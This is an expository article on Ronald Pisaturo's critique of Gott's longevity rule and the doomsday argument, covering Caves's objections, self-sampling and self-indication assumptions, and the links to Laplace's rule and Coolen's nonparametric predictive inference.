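# Pisaturo's "Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future" and the dispute over Gott's rule and the doomsday argument

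## Gott's rule, the doomsday argument and their critics, 1983 to 2008

In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Ronald Pisaturo (2009) disputes two arguments that use how long something has lasted to predict how much longer it will last. He holds that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached one plausible formula through faulty derivations. He also argues that the doomsday argument, which says we should expect human extinction sooner than we otherwise would, fails because it confuses the time humanity has left with its total duration.

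Both arguments start from the idea that we probably do not live at a special moment. Copernicus argued that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe, and astronomers now usually assume that our place in space is ordinary. The Copernican principle in time extends this assumption to the moment at which someone makes an observation. The physicist Brandon Carter had drawn a conclusion about extinction from this sort of reasoning by 1983 but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie put the argument clearly into print in 1989, as Bostrom recounts in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002). Gott independently developed a simpler version and published it in *Nature* on 27 May 1993.

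### Gott's rule

Gott had the idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, reprints his account. Gott reasoned that his visit came at no particular point in the Wall's history, so there was a 50 percent chance that it fell in the middle two quarters. The Wall would have three times its age left at the start of that period and a third of its age left at the end. Gott told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

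The general rule concerns a thing's present age A, its future duration F and its total duration T, where T = A + F. If the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between the beginning and the end, the chance that A is at most a fraction X of T is X (a random moment has a 25 percent chance of falling in the first quarter). The condition A ≤ XT is equivalent to T ≥ A/X, and subtracting A from both sides gives F ≥ (1/X − 1)A. If Y = 1/X − 1, then X = 1/(1+Y), so the chance that the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1+Y).

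With Y = 1 this gives an even chance that a thing will last as long again. Gott usually uses a 95 percent confidence interval, which leaves out 2.5 percent, or one fortieth, at each end. A thing has a 39/40 chance of lasting at least another 1/39 of its present age and a 1/40 chance of lasting at least another 39 times its present age, so there is a 95 percent chance that its remaining life falls between the two. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, takes *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, which gives us a further 5,100 to 7.8 million years. He finds it sobering that this range resembles the one for other mammals. Mammal species last about 2 million years on average, and from that figure alone he would predict that a random one will last between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years.

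### What the tests test

Gott wanted to make predictions that could fail, so on the day his *Nature* paper came out he looked up the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*. He telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running, and then noted when the shows closed. By his 2007 report, 40 had closed, all within their predicted 95 percent ranges, and the other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol* had been running for 7 days when he checked and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

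A larger test covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on that day. Assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100, the rule's predictions were right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. That is a success rate of 94.55 percent, very close to the predicted 95.

These high success rates are to be expected. In any large collection of things sampled without regard to age, about 95 percent will be in the middle 95 percent of their lifespans. The success rate confirms that the sample was fair, but it doesn't confirm the prediction for a single leader or show whose age we know. Suppose every dog lived exactly twelve years, and we took a large sample of dogs with ages spread evenly over those years. The 95 percent range would be right for 95 percent of the sample. But it would be wrong for every puppy under 3.6 months and every dog over 11.7 years, and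 right for all the others, so its chance of being right for a dog of known age would be either 0 or 100 percent.

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico and Gott's most persistent critic, tried to settle the point with a bet. In December 1999 he picked the six dogs that were more than ten years old from a notarized list of 24 belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that the rule applied to all 24 dogs or to one picked at random, but not to the oldest, which had been chosen for their age. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) reports that all six had died and that he would have won every bet.

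Gott's defence of the rule for the whole sample is sound. But he concedes a good deal in making it, because we know humanity's age and so cannot treat humanity as a random draw from a list of species whose ages we ignore.

The rule also looks better than it is because its ranges are so wide. For *Cats* the 95 percent range ran from 100 days to 415 years, and Caves remarks that anyone could have written down such a range without analysis. He prefers to look at the chances the rule assigns to very long runs. It gave *Nature*, 123 years old in 1993, an even chance of lasting another 123 years and one chance in ten of lasting another 1,107. If instead an established journal faces a constant risk of closing, with an average of 60 years to go, the chance of another 123 years drops to about 13 percent. Caves claims only that some such time scale exists and that the rule leaves it out, not that 60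 years is the right figure.

### Urns and birth ranks

The doomsday argument works differently. Bostrom's chapter illustrates it with two urns, one holding ten balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding a million numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw one ball from it at random, and get number 7. You then have to judge which urn the ball came from.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. It multiplies the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, which gives the odds afterwards (the posterior odds). Ball 7 had a 1/10 chance of being drawn from the small urn and a 1/1,000,000 chance from the large one, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. The coin made the prior odds even, so the posterior odds are 100,000 to 1 that you drew from the small urn, a probability of about 99.999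 percent.

Leslie replaces the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Someone alive at the start of this century has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion. Suppose that only two futures are possible, one with a total of 200 billion humans and one with 200 trillion, and that after considering risks such as wars and asteroids you give the short future a probability of 5 percent. Your exact rank is a thousand times more probable among 200 billion humans than among 200 trillion. Taking this into account raises the odds of the short future from 5:95 to 5,000:95, or a probability of about 98 percent.

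The doomsday argument needs an assumption to replace the random draw from an urn. Bostrom calls it the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers, or of some suitable class of them. Without it, nothing makes a birth rank of 60 billion a thousand times less probable in a long history than in a short one.

The result of the doomsday argument depends on the reference class, the group of which you count yourself a random member. Leslie thought that one could choose the class to suit the question, provided one adjusted the prior to match. Bostrom replied with the example of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. If you are convinced that this group will die out exactly when the human species does, and you give a 25 percent probability to that happening before 2100, the doomsday calculation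 yields a different posterior depending on whether you count yourself as a random human or as a random human who has heard of Crick and Watson. Adjusting the prior cannot remove the difference, because both calculations concern the same event and start from the same 25 percent prior.

Gott's rule has the same problem in another form, because its prediction depends on whether one counts years or births. Applied to 60 billion past births instead of 200,000 past years, the rule gives a 95 percent range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. Bostrom calculates that if the population levels off at 12 billion people who each live 80 years, there is a 75 percent chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years. When the rule is applied to years, the 75 percent limit is 600,000 years.

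A second assumption about observers, the self-indication assumption, has the opposite effect because it treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In Leslie's example, it multiplies the odds for the long future by a thousand, and your birth rank then divides them by a thousand, which returns you to the initial 5 percent. Dennis Dieks first discussed this response to the doomsday argument, and Olum (2000) defends it at length in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

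The physicist Ken Olum offers a thought experiment in which an experimenter with a very large pool of volunteers tosses a coin and fills ten numbered rooms on heads or a thousand on tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten. If she picked her subjects at random from the pool, you were a hundred times more likely to be picked on tails. That exactly offsets the lower chance of being put in one of the first ten rooms on tails, so the probability of heads stays at one half. If she had guaranteed you a place whatever the coin did, the probability of heads rises to 99 percent. Olum says that being born is like being picked at random. In the guaranteed version, at most nine other people could reason as you do, while everybody else in the thousand rooms would have started from different information, and he sees no reason to think that any of us has such a privilege.

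Both accepting and rejecting the self-indication assumption have counterintuitive consequences. Bostrom imagines two theories of the universe, equally well supported by the physics, of which one contains a trillion times more observers. Under the assumption, a "presumptuous philosopher" could announce that the larger universe is a trillion times more likely and tell the physicists not to bother with their experiment. Olum mostly accepts this, though he allows that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. To show the problem with rejecting the assumption, he borrows a case from Bostrom in which a nearby star has a 90 percent chance of exploding, and humanity firmly resolves to colonize space if it does and not otherwise. An explosion would then put us among the very earliest humans, so by doomsday reasoning the resolution seems to make the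 explosion improbable.

Leslie's argument and Gott's are easy to confuse because both end in warnings about extinction. Leslie's starts from your own prior and shifts it towards a smaller total, so someone who is confident enough in a long future can stay fairly confident. Gott's rule uses only the age, so your own estimate of the risks has no effect on the result. Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, point out that this can make Gott's the more optimistic of the two. A pessimist might see almost no hope of intelligent life lasting a million years, but Gott's rule puts the chance at one in five.

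### Caves's objection

Caves argues against Gott by making the dog problem exact. He considers a huge collection of things of one kind, which start at random times and last for various lengths of time, and keeps only those now in progress. Among those with a given total duration, present ages are spread evenly from zero to that total, so a fraction 1/(1+Y) of them have at least Y times their age still to go. The same fraction holds for every total duration and therefore for the whole collection, however long such things usually last. Gott's rule is therefore true of a thing picked from the collection by someone who does not know its age, but it is useless to that person, because without the age, "Y times its age" is not a definite number of years.

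Once you learn a thing's age, only the members of the collection with that age are relevant. The chance that it will last at least another Y times its age is the number of such things that ever reach (1+Y) times that age, divided by the number that reach that age. This ratio depends entirely on the prior, which describes how long things of that kind tend to last.

Caves illustrates the point by imagining that you walk into a woman's fiftieth birthday party by mistake. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of passing 150, although its 95 percent range, from 1.28 to 1,950 more years, looks harmless. An excited atom with an average lifetime of 20 minutes is a clearer example, because its age doesn't affect how much longer it will last. If it has already lasted 15 minutes, Gott's rule gives it a 20 percent chance of surviving another hour, but the true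 figure is about 5 percent.

Gott's rule holds at every age for exactly one prior, in which the share of things that survive to a duration T falls in proportion to 1/T. Half of those that reach any given age then go on to double it. The probability density of this prior is proportional to 1/T². Caves concludes that one may use the rule as a predictor when one cannot identify any time scale for the thing in question, and he thinks this is rare.

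Broadway comes fairly close. Olum collected the running times (T) of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990 and found that, past a peak at 50 to 100 days, the density fell off roughly as T to the power −1.7. This partly explains Gott's success with long-running shows. The rule did badly for very new ones. It gives a show four days into its run a 97.5 percent chance of closing within the next 156 days, but in Olum's data only 78 percent of such shows closed in that time.

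### Gott's reply of 1994

Gott's 1993 paper did not mention priors. P. Buch objected to this in a letter to *Nature* the following year, and Gott responded by supplying one. He took the prior density for the total duration T to be proportional to 1/T, a choice that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys and gives the range from 1 to 10 years the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. For a given T, the probability density for observing the thing at its present age A is also 1/T, provided T is at least A. The posterior density is proportional to the product of the two, 1/T², and normalizes to A/T² for T ≥ A. The probability that T exceeds (1+Y)A is therefore 1/(1+Y), which is Gott's rule, now conditional on the known age.

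Jeffreys had used the same prior for a traveller who arrives in a strange town and sees tram number 100. If the trams are numbered consecutively from 1, there is an even chance that the town has at least 200 trams.

Caves accepts Gott's arithmetic but rejects his set-up. A thing that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be in progress when an observer arrives, so one must multiply the prior by the duration T before dividing by T for the age. The two factors cancel, leaving the original prior with durations shorter than the present age excluded. Gott's rule then requires a prior proportional to 1/T², not 1/T. (Olum notes that the self-indication assumption undoes the doomsday argument through a cancellation of the same form.) Gott replies that the extra factor matters only if one has real data on durations. If the typical scale is unknown, applying the weighting separately for each possible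 scale and then averaging over all of them gives 1/T again.

The dispute over exponents matters less than it seems, because with either exponent the rule assumes that we have no idea of the scale. Olum's objection seems to me more damaging, because it concerns what people actually believe. Gott had suggested cutting the prior off at an enormous duration, such as 10 to the power 5,000,000 years. On that prior, a newly built Berlin Wall had about a one in a million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

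Gott restricts the rule to certain cases. In the 1994 reply he agreed that an atom's age adds nothing if you know its rate of decay, and he would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the beginning. He told Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, that the formula is "maybe the best estimate you have in cases where your prior information is weak". His predictions for Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days on 27 May 1993, show how he thinks better information should be used. The rule alone predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and the constitutional limit on terms, together with past rates of death, resignation and re-election, narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days.

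Gott has not always kept to the restriction. He applied the rule to himself at age 46.3, and Caves observes that this gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

In 2008 the two sides still disagreed about whether humanity is a case where we have little other information. Gott says it is, because we have no records of how long other intelligent species last and any other prior would be speculation. Bostrom answers that we have plenty of relevant information about our own prospects, and Caves argues that our survival probably depends on what we do now and in the future. One critic, Bradley Monton, had attacked Gott's reasoning in Monton and Roush (2001), *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, but added a note in 2005 saying he now thought it "mostly right" where other information is lacking. He went on to defend its central idea with Brian Kierland.

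## The 2009 charge that the doomsday argument confuses future with total duration

In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Pisaturo considers the confusion of future with total duration the key error in the doomsday argument, though he grants that the argument seems to agree partly with common sense. He calls Gott's arguments flawed and contradictory, and shows that the one conclusion he finds plausible is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue.

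Pisaturo (2011), in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, traces the error to a few pages of Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*. Leslie first states Bayes' theorem for hypotheses about how many people there will ever have been. But the probabilities he then fills in are about births still to come, comparing the next 150 years with many thousands of centuries.

### The equation

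According to Pisaturo, the doomsday argument relies on the equivalent of this equation:

P(HTS | Dp X) / P(HTL | Dp X) = ( P(HFS | X) / P(HFL | X) ) × ( P(Dp | HTS X) / P(Dp | HTL X) )

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. X is the prior information, meaning what we know before taking the past duration into account, and Dp is the fact that the thing has lasted a certain time so far. HTS and HTL are the hypotheses that its total duration will be short or long. HFS and HFL are the hypotheses that its future duration will be short or long. One can count any of these durations in births instead of years.

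The left side is the posterior odds of a short total duration against a long one. The last factor on the right is the ratio of the past duration's probability under a short total to its probability under a long one. Under Bayes' theorem, the other factor should be the prior odds of a short total, P(HTS | X) / P(HTL | X). The equation has the prior odds of a short future instead, which Pisaturo calls an invalid application of the theorem.

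By Leslie's figures, another 150 years would add roughly 20 billion births to the 60 billion so far, so extinction at that point would mean a total of 80 billion. Pisaturo suggests 80 trillion as the long alternative. Suppose you survey the risks and consider the two totals equally likely. As with the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, your exact birth rank is 1,000 times more probable under the smaller total. The odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor of the smaller total, and the probability of doom within 150 years rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

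Pisaturo objects to the even odds that the argument starts with. You reached them by thinking about what might kill us in the next 150 years, so they are odds on 20 billion more births. To turn them into odds on a total of 80 billion, you have to add the 60 billion births that have already happened, but the prior should be the odds for someone who does not yet know that number. For that person, 20 billion more births might bring the total to 21 billion or to 900 billion. Pisaturo says that without knowing one's birth rank, it is "absurd" to assume that 20 billion more births and a total of 80 billion are equally probable.

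The probability of a short future can be much lower than the probability of a short total. Suppose someone knows that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 80 billion or 80 trillion, finds both equally likely, and has no idea of their own birth rank. If they reason as though they were a random human, as self-sampling requires, they have a one in four chance of being among the last 20 billion people if the total is 80 billion, and almost no chance if it is 80 trillion. They should therefore give a probability of about 12.5 percent to there being at most 20 billion more births, even though they give 50 percent to the smaller total.

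### Correcting the equation

Pisaturo works through numerical examples of two possible corrections, which consistently use either future durations or total durations. He concludes that neither supports the doomsday argument's shift towards a short future. The calculations that follow apply both corrections to Leslie's births and are only illustrations.

When future durations are used throughout, the last factor is the probability of 60 billion past births if 20 billion more will follow, divided by their probability if nearly 80 trillion more will follow. If the number of past births has no bearing on the number still to come, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay even.

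A change to Bostrom's urns has the same effect. In his version, a coin toss decides whether the urn holds ten balls or a million, and you then draw from the full urn. Suppose instead that you draw number 7 from an urn that so far holds only seven balls, and someone then tosses a coin to decide whether to top it up to ten or to a million. The chances of the two totals are still even, but the number on your ball is now no evidence for either.

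Proponents of the doomsday argument think that we resemble a random draw from all the people who will ever live. Leslie, himself a proponent, weakened this claim in 2008, when he allowed that such arguments may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion if the world is not deterministic. If nothing has yet settled how many people there will be, there is not yet a complete population to draw from.

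The first correction also has a weak point, because past and future may not be independent. If we are unsure how dangerous the world is, long survival suggests it is fairly safe, which makes a long future more likely. But this reasoning counts against the doomsday argument's conclusion, and Pisaturo's own prediction rule relies on it.

The second correction damages the doomsayer's argument less than it first appears to. If the argument uses total durations throughout, anyone who accepts self-sampling must still accept the factor of 1,000, and only the starting odds change. Suppose that even odds are your considered opinion given everything you know, including that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. Then your odds on the short total must have been 1 to 1,000 before you took account of your rank, which brought them up to even. If your considered opinion is that the short total has a 5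 percent chance, the earlier odds must have been 1 to 19,000. Multiplying your considered odds by 1,000 would count your rank twice.

A doomsayer could instead look for a prior over total births that actually ignores birth rank. A list of present dangers won't supply one, and the result depends enormously on which prior is used. Schwarz (2024), in *Reasoning about doom*, tries giving equal prior probability to every total from 1 to 10 to the power 100. Once birth rank is taken into account, the probability of any particular total is inversely proportional to its size, so a total of exactly 100 billion is a thousand times more probable than exactly 100 trillion. But there are so many more large totals than small ones that, with 60 billion births so far, the chance of a total above 80 trillion is about 96.5 percent. Gott's 1994 prior, which favours small totals even before birth rank is considered,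 makes that chance less than 0.1 percent.

Pisaturo exempts only Gott's 1994 derivation from his charge, because it uses total duration throughout. When a commenter on his 2011 post said they had run a doomsday calculation entirely in total durations, Pisaturo replied that they had used Gott's prior, so the same exception applied. But using total duration consistently doesn't make the prior a good one, and Olum's complaint that it fits nobody's actual beliefs still applies.

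### Do risk estimates already include our birth rank?

The doomsday argument can change someone's mind only if their ordinary estimate of the risk of extinction leaves out our birth rank. Leslie thought that his own estimate left it out. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) says that he at first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 percent, based on a list of threats that included nuclear war, engineered diseases, loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming and accidents in high-energy physics. The doomsday argument led him to raise this to 40 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 13, far less than the factor of 1,000 in the two-total example.

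Leslie treats his place in the order of human births as further evidence, separate from everything on the list. If humanity dies out soon, about one in ten of all the people who ever lived will have been alive at the same time as him. If it colonizes the galaxy, the figure might be less than one in ten million. He thinks we should be reluctant to believe we are so exceptional when early extinction is fairly plausible.

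But Leslie's 5 percent depends heavily on knowing the date. He worries about nuclear weapons after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and he thinks a disaster with self-replicating nanomachines probably couldn't happen for another two or three centuries. Someone who did not know whether they lived in 1996, in the Stone Age or long after the colonization of the galaxy could not have used his list of threats to estimate the risk over the next five centuries. Leslie may never have consciously used his birth rank, but he used facts that roughly reveal it, so Pisaturo's charge seems right about this passage.

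Mark Greenberg had made a similar objection ten years before Pisaturo's paper, in *Apocalypse Not Just Now* (*London Review of Books*, 1999). He pointed out that the hypotheses "Doom Soon" and "Doom Delayed" both start from the present, and that our estimates of their probabilities already draw on how many humans have lived so far. Anyone who considers the argument is certain to be alive at the starting point of both hypotheses, so being alive then can't favour either.

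Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, replies that one can avoid the difficulty by naming fixed totals, such as 200 billion and 200 trillion, instead of describing doom as soon or late. The hypotheses then mean the same thing whatever the speaker's date, but their prior probabilities still need a source. Bostrom says the only legitimate source is an empirical assessment of the threats to human survival, and that doomsayers should use the same prior as everybody else. If that prior already reflects the date, Pisaturo's objection still applies to the reworded hypotheses.

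Bostrom gives a more careful defence in *The Doomsday Argument*. He says the doomsayer asks you only to divide what you already know into two parts, decide what you should believe on the first part alone, and then add the second. The order in which you consider your evidence should not affect your conclusion. Dividing the evidence is easy with an urn, because you can imagine a minute between drawing the ball and looking at its number, and ask what you would have believed during that minute.

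Nobody has ever spent such a minute ignorant of their birth rank, so the doomsayer has to imagine one. You would have to not know your rank but still have all your other relevant evidence, such as evidence about germ warfare and asteroids, and learning your rank would have to return you to your present state of knowledge. Removing one piece of knowledge while leaving everything else in place can be hard. Bostrom gives the example of not knowing whether there have ever been clouds in the sky. You might never have been outdoors, or you might have seen the fluffy white things but suspect that they are cotton candy, and your other beliefs would depend on which was the case.

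Bostrom tries out one candidate, in which scientists tell you that humans are either the only intelligent species or one of a million similar species spread through space and time. If there are a million, you don't know your rank among all observers, but you still know that you are about the 60 billionth *human*. You can therefore refuse to treat yourself as a random human, and the doomsday calculation then lacks the probabilities it needs. Bostrom admits that the attempt fails and that it is unclear whether a suitable situation is conceivable. He calls this a loose end, but it is a serious one, because without such a situation doomsayers have not shown that ordinary risk estimates can serve as a prior that ignores birth rank.

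### Forgetting the date

The philosopher Dennis Dieks had been making a related argument for some years. In *The Probability of Doom*, Dieks (2001) calls the doomsday argument formally valid but ineffective. The doomsday argument relates prior probabilities to posterior ones but gives no reason to think that the probabilities we ordinarily use are the prior ones.

Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, goes further and argues that our ordinary probabilities already reflect our place in history. We can use a scientific estimate to predict what will happen in the next century only because we know when we are living relative to those events. If we forgot the date, our degrees of belief should change drastically, and learning it again would cancel the change. In the example with 80 billion and 80 trillion births, a person who started with even odds and forgot the date would move to odds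 of 1,000 to 1 against the short history, then return to even odds after relearning the date.

Dieks applies the same analysis to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the usual version, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. "Halfers" say she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3.

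Now the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. By Bayes' theorem, the thirder's probability for heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the ordinary probability for a fair coin, and the halfer's rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Heads is like an early doom and Monday is like an early birth rank, so the halfer has made a doomsday shift. The experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and the halfer would then favour heads on a fair toss that has not happened yet. Dieks concludes that thirders should consider the doomsday argument ineffective, while halfers should agree that doom is imminent, and he thinks the halfers are wrong.

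Pisaturo acknowledges some similarity between his argument and the version Dieks published in 2007, but says his own does not rely on self-sampling. Dieks can accept the doomsayer's thousandfold shift because he thinks forgetting the date produces an equal shift in the opposite direction, which he says does not depend on the self-indication assumption. Pisaturo rejects both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.

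In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives another reason why our birth rank might not be new evidence. He starts from the self-indication assumption, which favours the longer history by a factor of a thousand. Each of us also knows "I am here now", and knows that exactly one person occupies this place and time whether humanity's future is short or long. Under self-sampling, that knowledge favours the short history by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. It also guarantees that we come before everybody who will exist only if the history is long. Our exact birth rank then adds nothing to the case for early extinction, because it could only show that we are early in this sense, which we already knew. This argument is of little use to Pisaturo because its first step needs the self-indication assumption.

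### A case without the confusion

Pisaturo's charge is much weaker against a variant of the doomsday argument that Schwarz describes. In it, humanity has built a device that will either kill everyone or ensure our survival among the planets for millions of years. It will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and nobody has been able to measure that digit. A probability of 1/2 that the digit is even seems reasonable whether or not you know your birth rank, because the digit has nothing to do with when you live. The same prior therefore applies to both the total number of humans and the future number. The doomsday calculation still makes it almost certain that the digit is even. This seems unreasonable to Schwarz, as it will to most people, but a confusion of future with total duration cannot be what is wrong with it.

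The trouble must lie in how one treats one's own rank. The number of people who lived before the device is the same whether the digit is even or odd, so that number alone is no evidence about the digit. But under self-sampling, being born before the device looks like a remarkable coincidence if the digit is odd, with millions of years of people still to come. To keep the probability at 1/2, one has to either offset the effect of self-sampling, as thirders do, or reject self-sampling. Pisaturo rejects it, using a separate argument based on risks that change over time.

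## Pisaturo's own rule for predicting from past survival, 2009 to 2011

Pisaturo still thinks a thing's age helps to predict its future, because long survival suggests that its circumstances are fairly safe. In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* he quantifies this idea using nonparametric predictive inference, a statistical method that makes very few assumptions about the process that produced the data. He later expanded the paper into a short e-book, *The Longevity Argument*, and announced it on 14 August 2011 in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

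### Laplace's rule and Gott's

The 2009 paper calls Gott's formula mathematically equivalent to a much older one, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that you consider every value from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. After n successes in n trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another success at (n+1)/(n+2). If that trial succeeds too, the chance for the one after it is (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. To find the chance that the next m trials all succeed, you multiply these fractions together. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves:

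P(next m all succeed) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

If each year of survival counts as a success, m must equal Yn for a thing n years old to last another Y times its age. As n grows, the fraction approaches 1/(1+Y), which is Gott's rule. For a thing 100 years old, Laplace's rule gives a 101/201 chance, or 50.2 percent, of lasting another 100 years, and Gott's rule gives 50 percent.

The difference is larger when there are only a few trials, and the number of trials depends on how one divides up the time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists estimating the chance that a region with no earthquakes in the past decade will have none in the next. The first treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the second treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52 percent. They disagree because, before looking at any data, the first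 gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. The chance of t more quiet years after T quiet ones is then 1/(1 + t/T), which is Gott's rule again.

Laplace's rule can also greatly overstate the chance of something that has never happened. It gives a bridge that opened this morning an even chance of standing a year from now if we count in years, but only one chance in 366 if we count in days. Sevilla and Erdil explain that the rule in effect adds one imaginary failure to the record, and that their own version does the same. They warn that it will be a poor guide when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have been watching for only a short time. Leaving out the imaginary failure doesn't solve this, because their formula then gives the event no chance of ever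 happening.

### Hill's gaps and Coolen's range

The method Pisaturo prefers starts from an assumption that the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1968 for cases where we know almost nothing about the distribution behind the measurements. Any n measurements divide the number line into n+1 gaps, including the open-ended ones below the lowest and above the highest. Hill assumed that the next measurement is equally likely to fall in any of these gaps. If you have measured the heights of three people, the fourth has a one in four chance of being the tallest so far. Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, quotes Hill's opinion that this assumption is arguably "the fundamental solution to the problem of induction", the problem of what justifies using the past to predict the future.

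Survival is a yes-or-no outcome, so there are no measurements to put in order. Frank Coolen, a statistician at Durham University whom Pisaturo thanks for comments on his paper, addressed this problem in *Low structure imprecise predictive inference for Bayes' problem* (1998). He adapted an idea of Thomas Bayes, treating each success or failure as the visible result of a hidden measurement. A trial succeeds if its measurement falls on one side of an unknown threshold and fails if it falls on the other.

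For a building, the hidden measurement could be the greatest strain it undergoes each year, and the threshold could be its strength. If it has stood for 100 years, its strength exceeds the largest strain so far. Next year's strain is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 gaps below, between and above the 100 past strains. In 100 of these gaps, the strain is below the past record, so the building survives. In the top gap, the strain sets a new record and the building may or may not survive. The chance of surviving the year is therefore at least 100/101 and could be as high as 1.

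The same reasoning works for the next 100 years. There is an even chance that the largest strain of the 200 years has already happened, in which case the building is sure to survive. If the largest strain is still to come, Hill's assumption does not determine whether the building can withstand it. So the building's survival for another century has a lower probability of 50 percent and an upper probability of 100 percent.

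In general, after n successes in n trials, Coolen's formulas give these bounds on the chance that the next m trials all succeed:

lower probability = n/(n+m), upper probability = 1

The formulas in Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner's *Nonparametric predictive comparison of proportions* lead to the same result. The upper probability of at least one failure in the m trials is m/(n+m), and subtracting this from 1 gives n/(n+m).

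If m = Yn, the lower probability is exactly 1/(1+Y), whether one counts in years or days. Gott's rule therefore gives the bottom of Coolen's range, and Laplace's rule gives a value just above it. The derivation treats the years alike but does not assume that the present is a random moment in the building's history, so one can keep Gott's formula without his Copernican principle.

The 2011 e-book is more specific about Gott's formula than the 2009 paper. It treats the formula as a plausible worst case, in some contexts, for anyone who hopes a thing will last. Pisaturo says in *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong* that Gott underestimates longevity and that his probabilities are lower bounds, which Coolen's formula helps explain.

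This reading removes the upper limit of Gott's 95 percent interval. For a thing 100 years old, the interval runs from 2.6 to 3,900 more years. The lower limit stands, because the chance of lasting at least another 2.6 years is 39/40 or more. But Gott's 1/40 chance of lasting more than another 3,900 years becomes a chance of *at least* 1/40, which sets no upper limit. For humanity, one would keep Gott's minimum of 5,100 more years and drop his maximum of 7.8 million.

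### When the worst case is not the worst

Gott's rule gives the worst case only when the prediction is based on Hill's assumption and the record of survival alone. Other information can justify a lower figure, as it does in Caves's examples of the excited atom and the fifty-year-old woman.

Coolen warns about this kind of misuse. His method requires the trials to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results carries no information. If a coin came up heads 416 times in a row and then tails 584 times in a row, one might well refuse to treat the next spin as similar to all the others. For the same reason, one might refuse to treat a civilization's next century like its earlier ones if it has recently acquired nuclear weapons.

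### What a wide range is good for

The two ends of a range from 50 to 100 percent have different uses. Coolen (2011), in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk*, suggests treating the lower probability as the evidence for an event, and the gap between the upper probability and 1 as the evidence against it. An unbroken record of survival contains no evidence of failure, so the upper probability is 1. The lower probability measures how strongly the record supports further survival, and it falls as one looks further ahead. For something 100 years old, it is 99 percent for surviving one more year and 10 percent for surviving another 900.

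Engineers can base safety decisions on the lower end of the probability range. In *Imprecise Reliability*, Coolen and Utkin mention the problem of deciding how many failure-free operations to require before accepting a system for critical use. After n operations without failure, the lower probability that the next ten will all succeed is n/(n+10), so raising it to 99 percent takes 990 successes.

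At the pessimistic end, the upper estimate of the failure rate depends on how far ahead one looks, as Coolen points out in *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures* (2006), which Pisaturo also draws on. For the thing 100 years old, the lower probability of surviving one more year corresponds to a risk of about 1 percent. The lower probability of surviving the next 900 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.26 percent a year. Applying the one-year risk to all 900 years would give a survival chance of about 0.01 percent instead of 10 percent.

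### Geysers and marriages

Monton and Kierland had already used a different argument to defend the idea that greater age often indicates a longer future. They imagine a visitor to a park who knows nothing about how long geysers spout. Signs show that one has been spouting for 10 minutes and another for years. It would be surprising if the older one stopped within a few minutes, but not if the newer one did. They call this change in expectations a "Gott-like shift".

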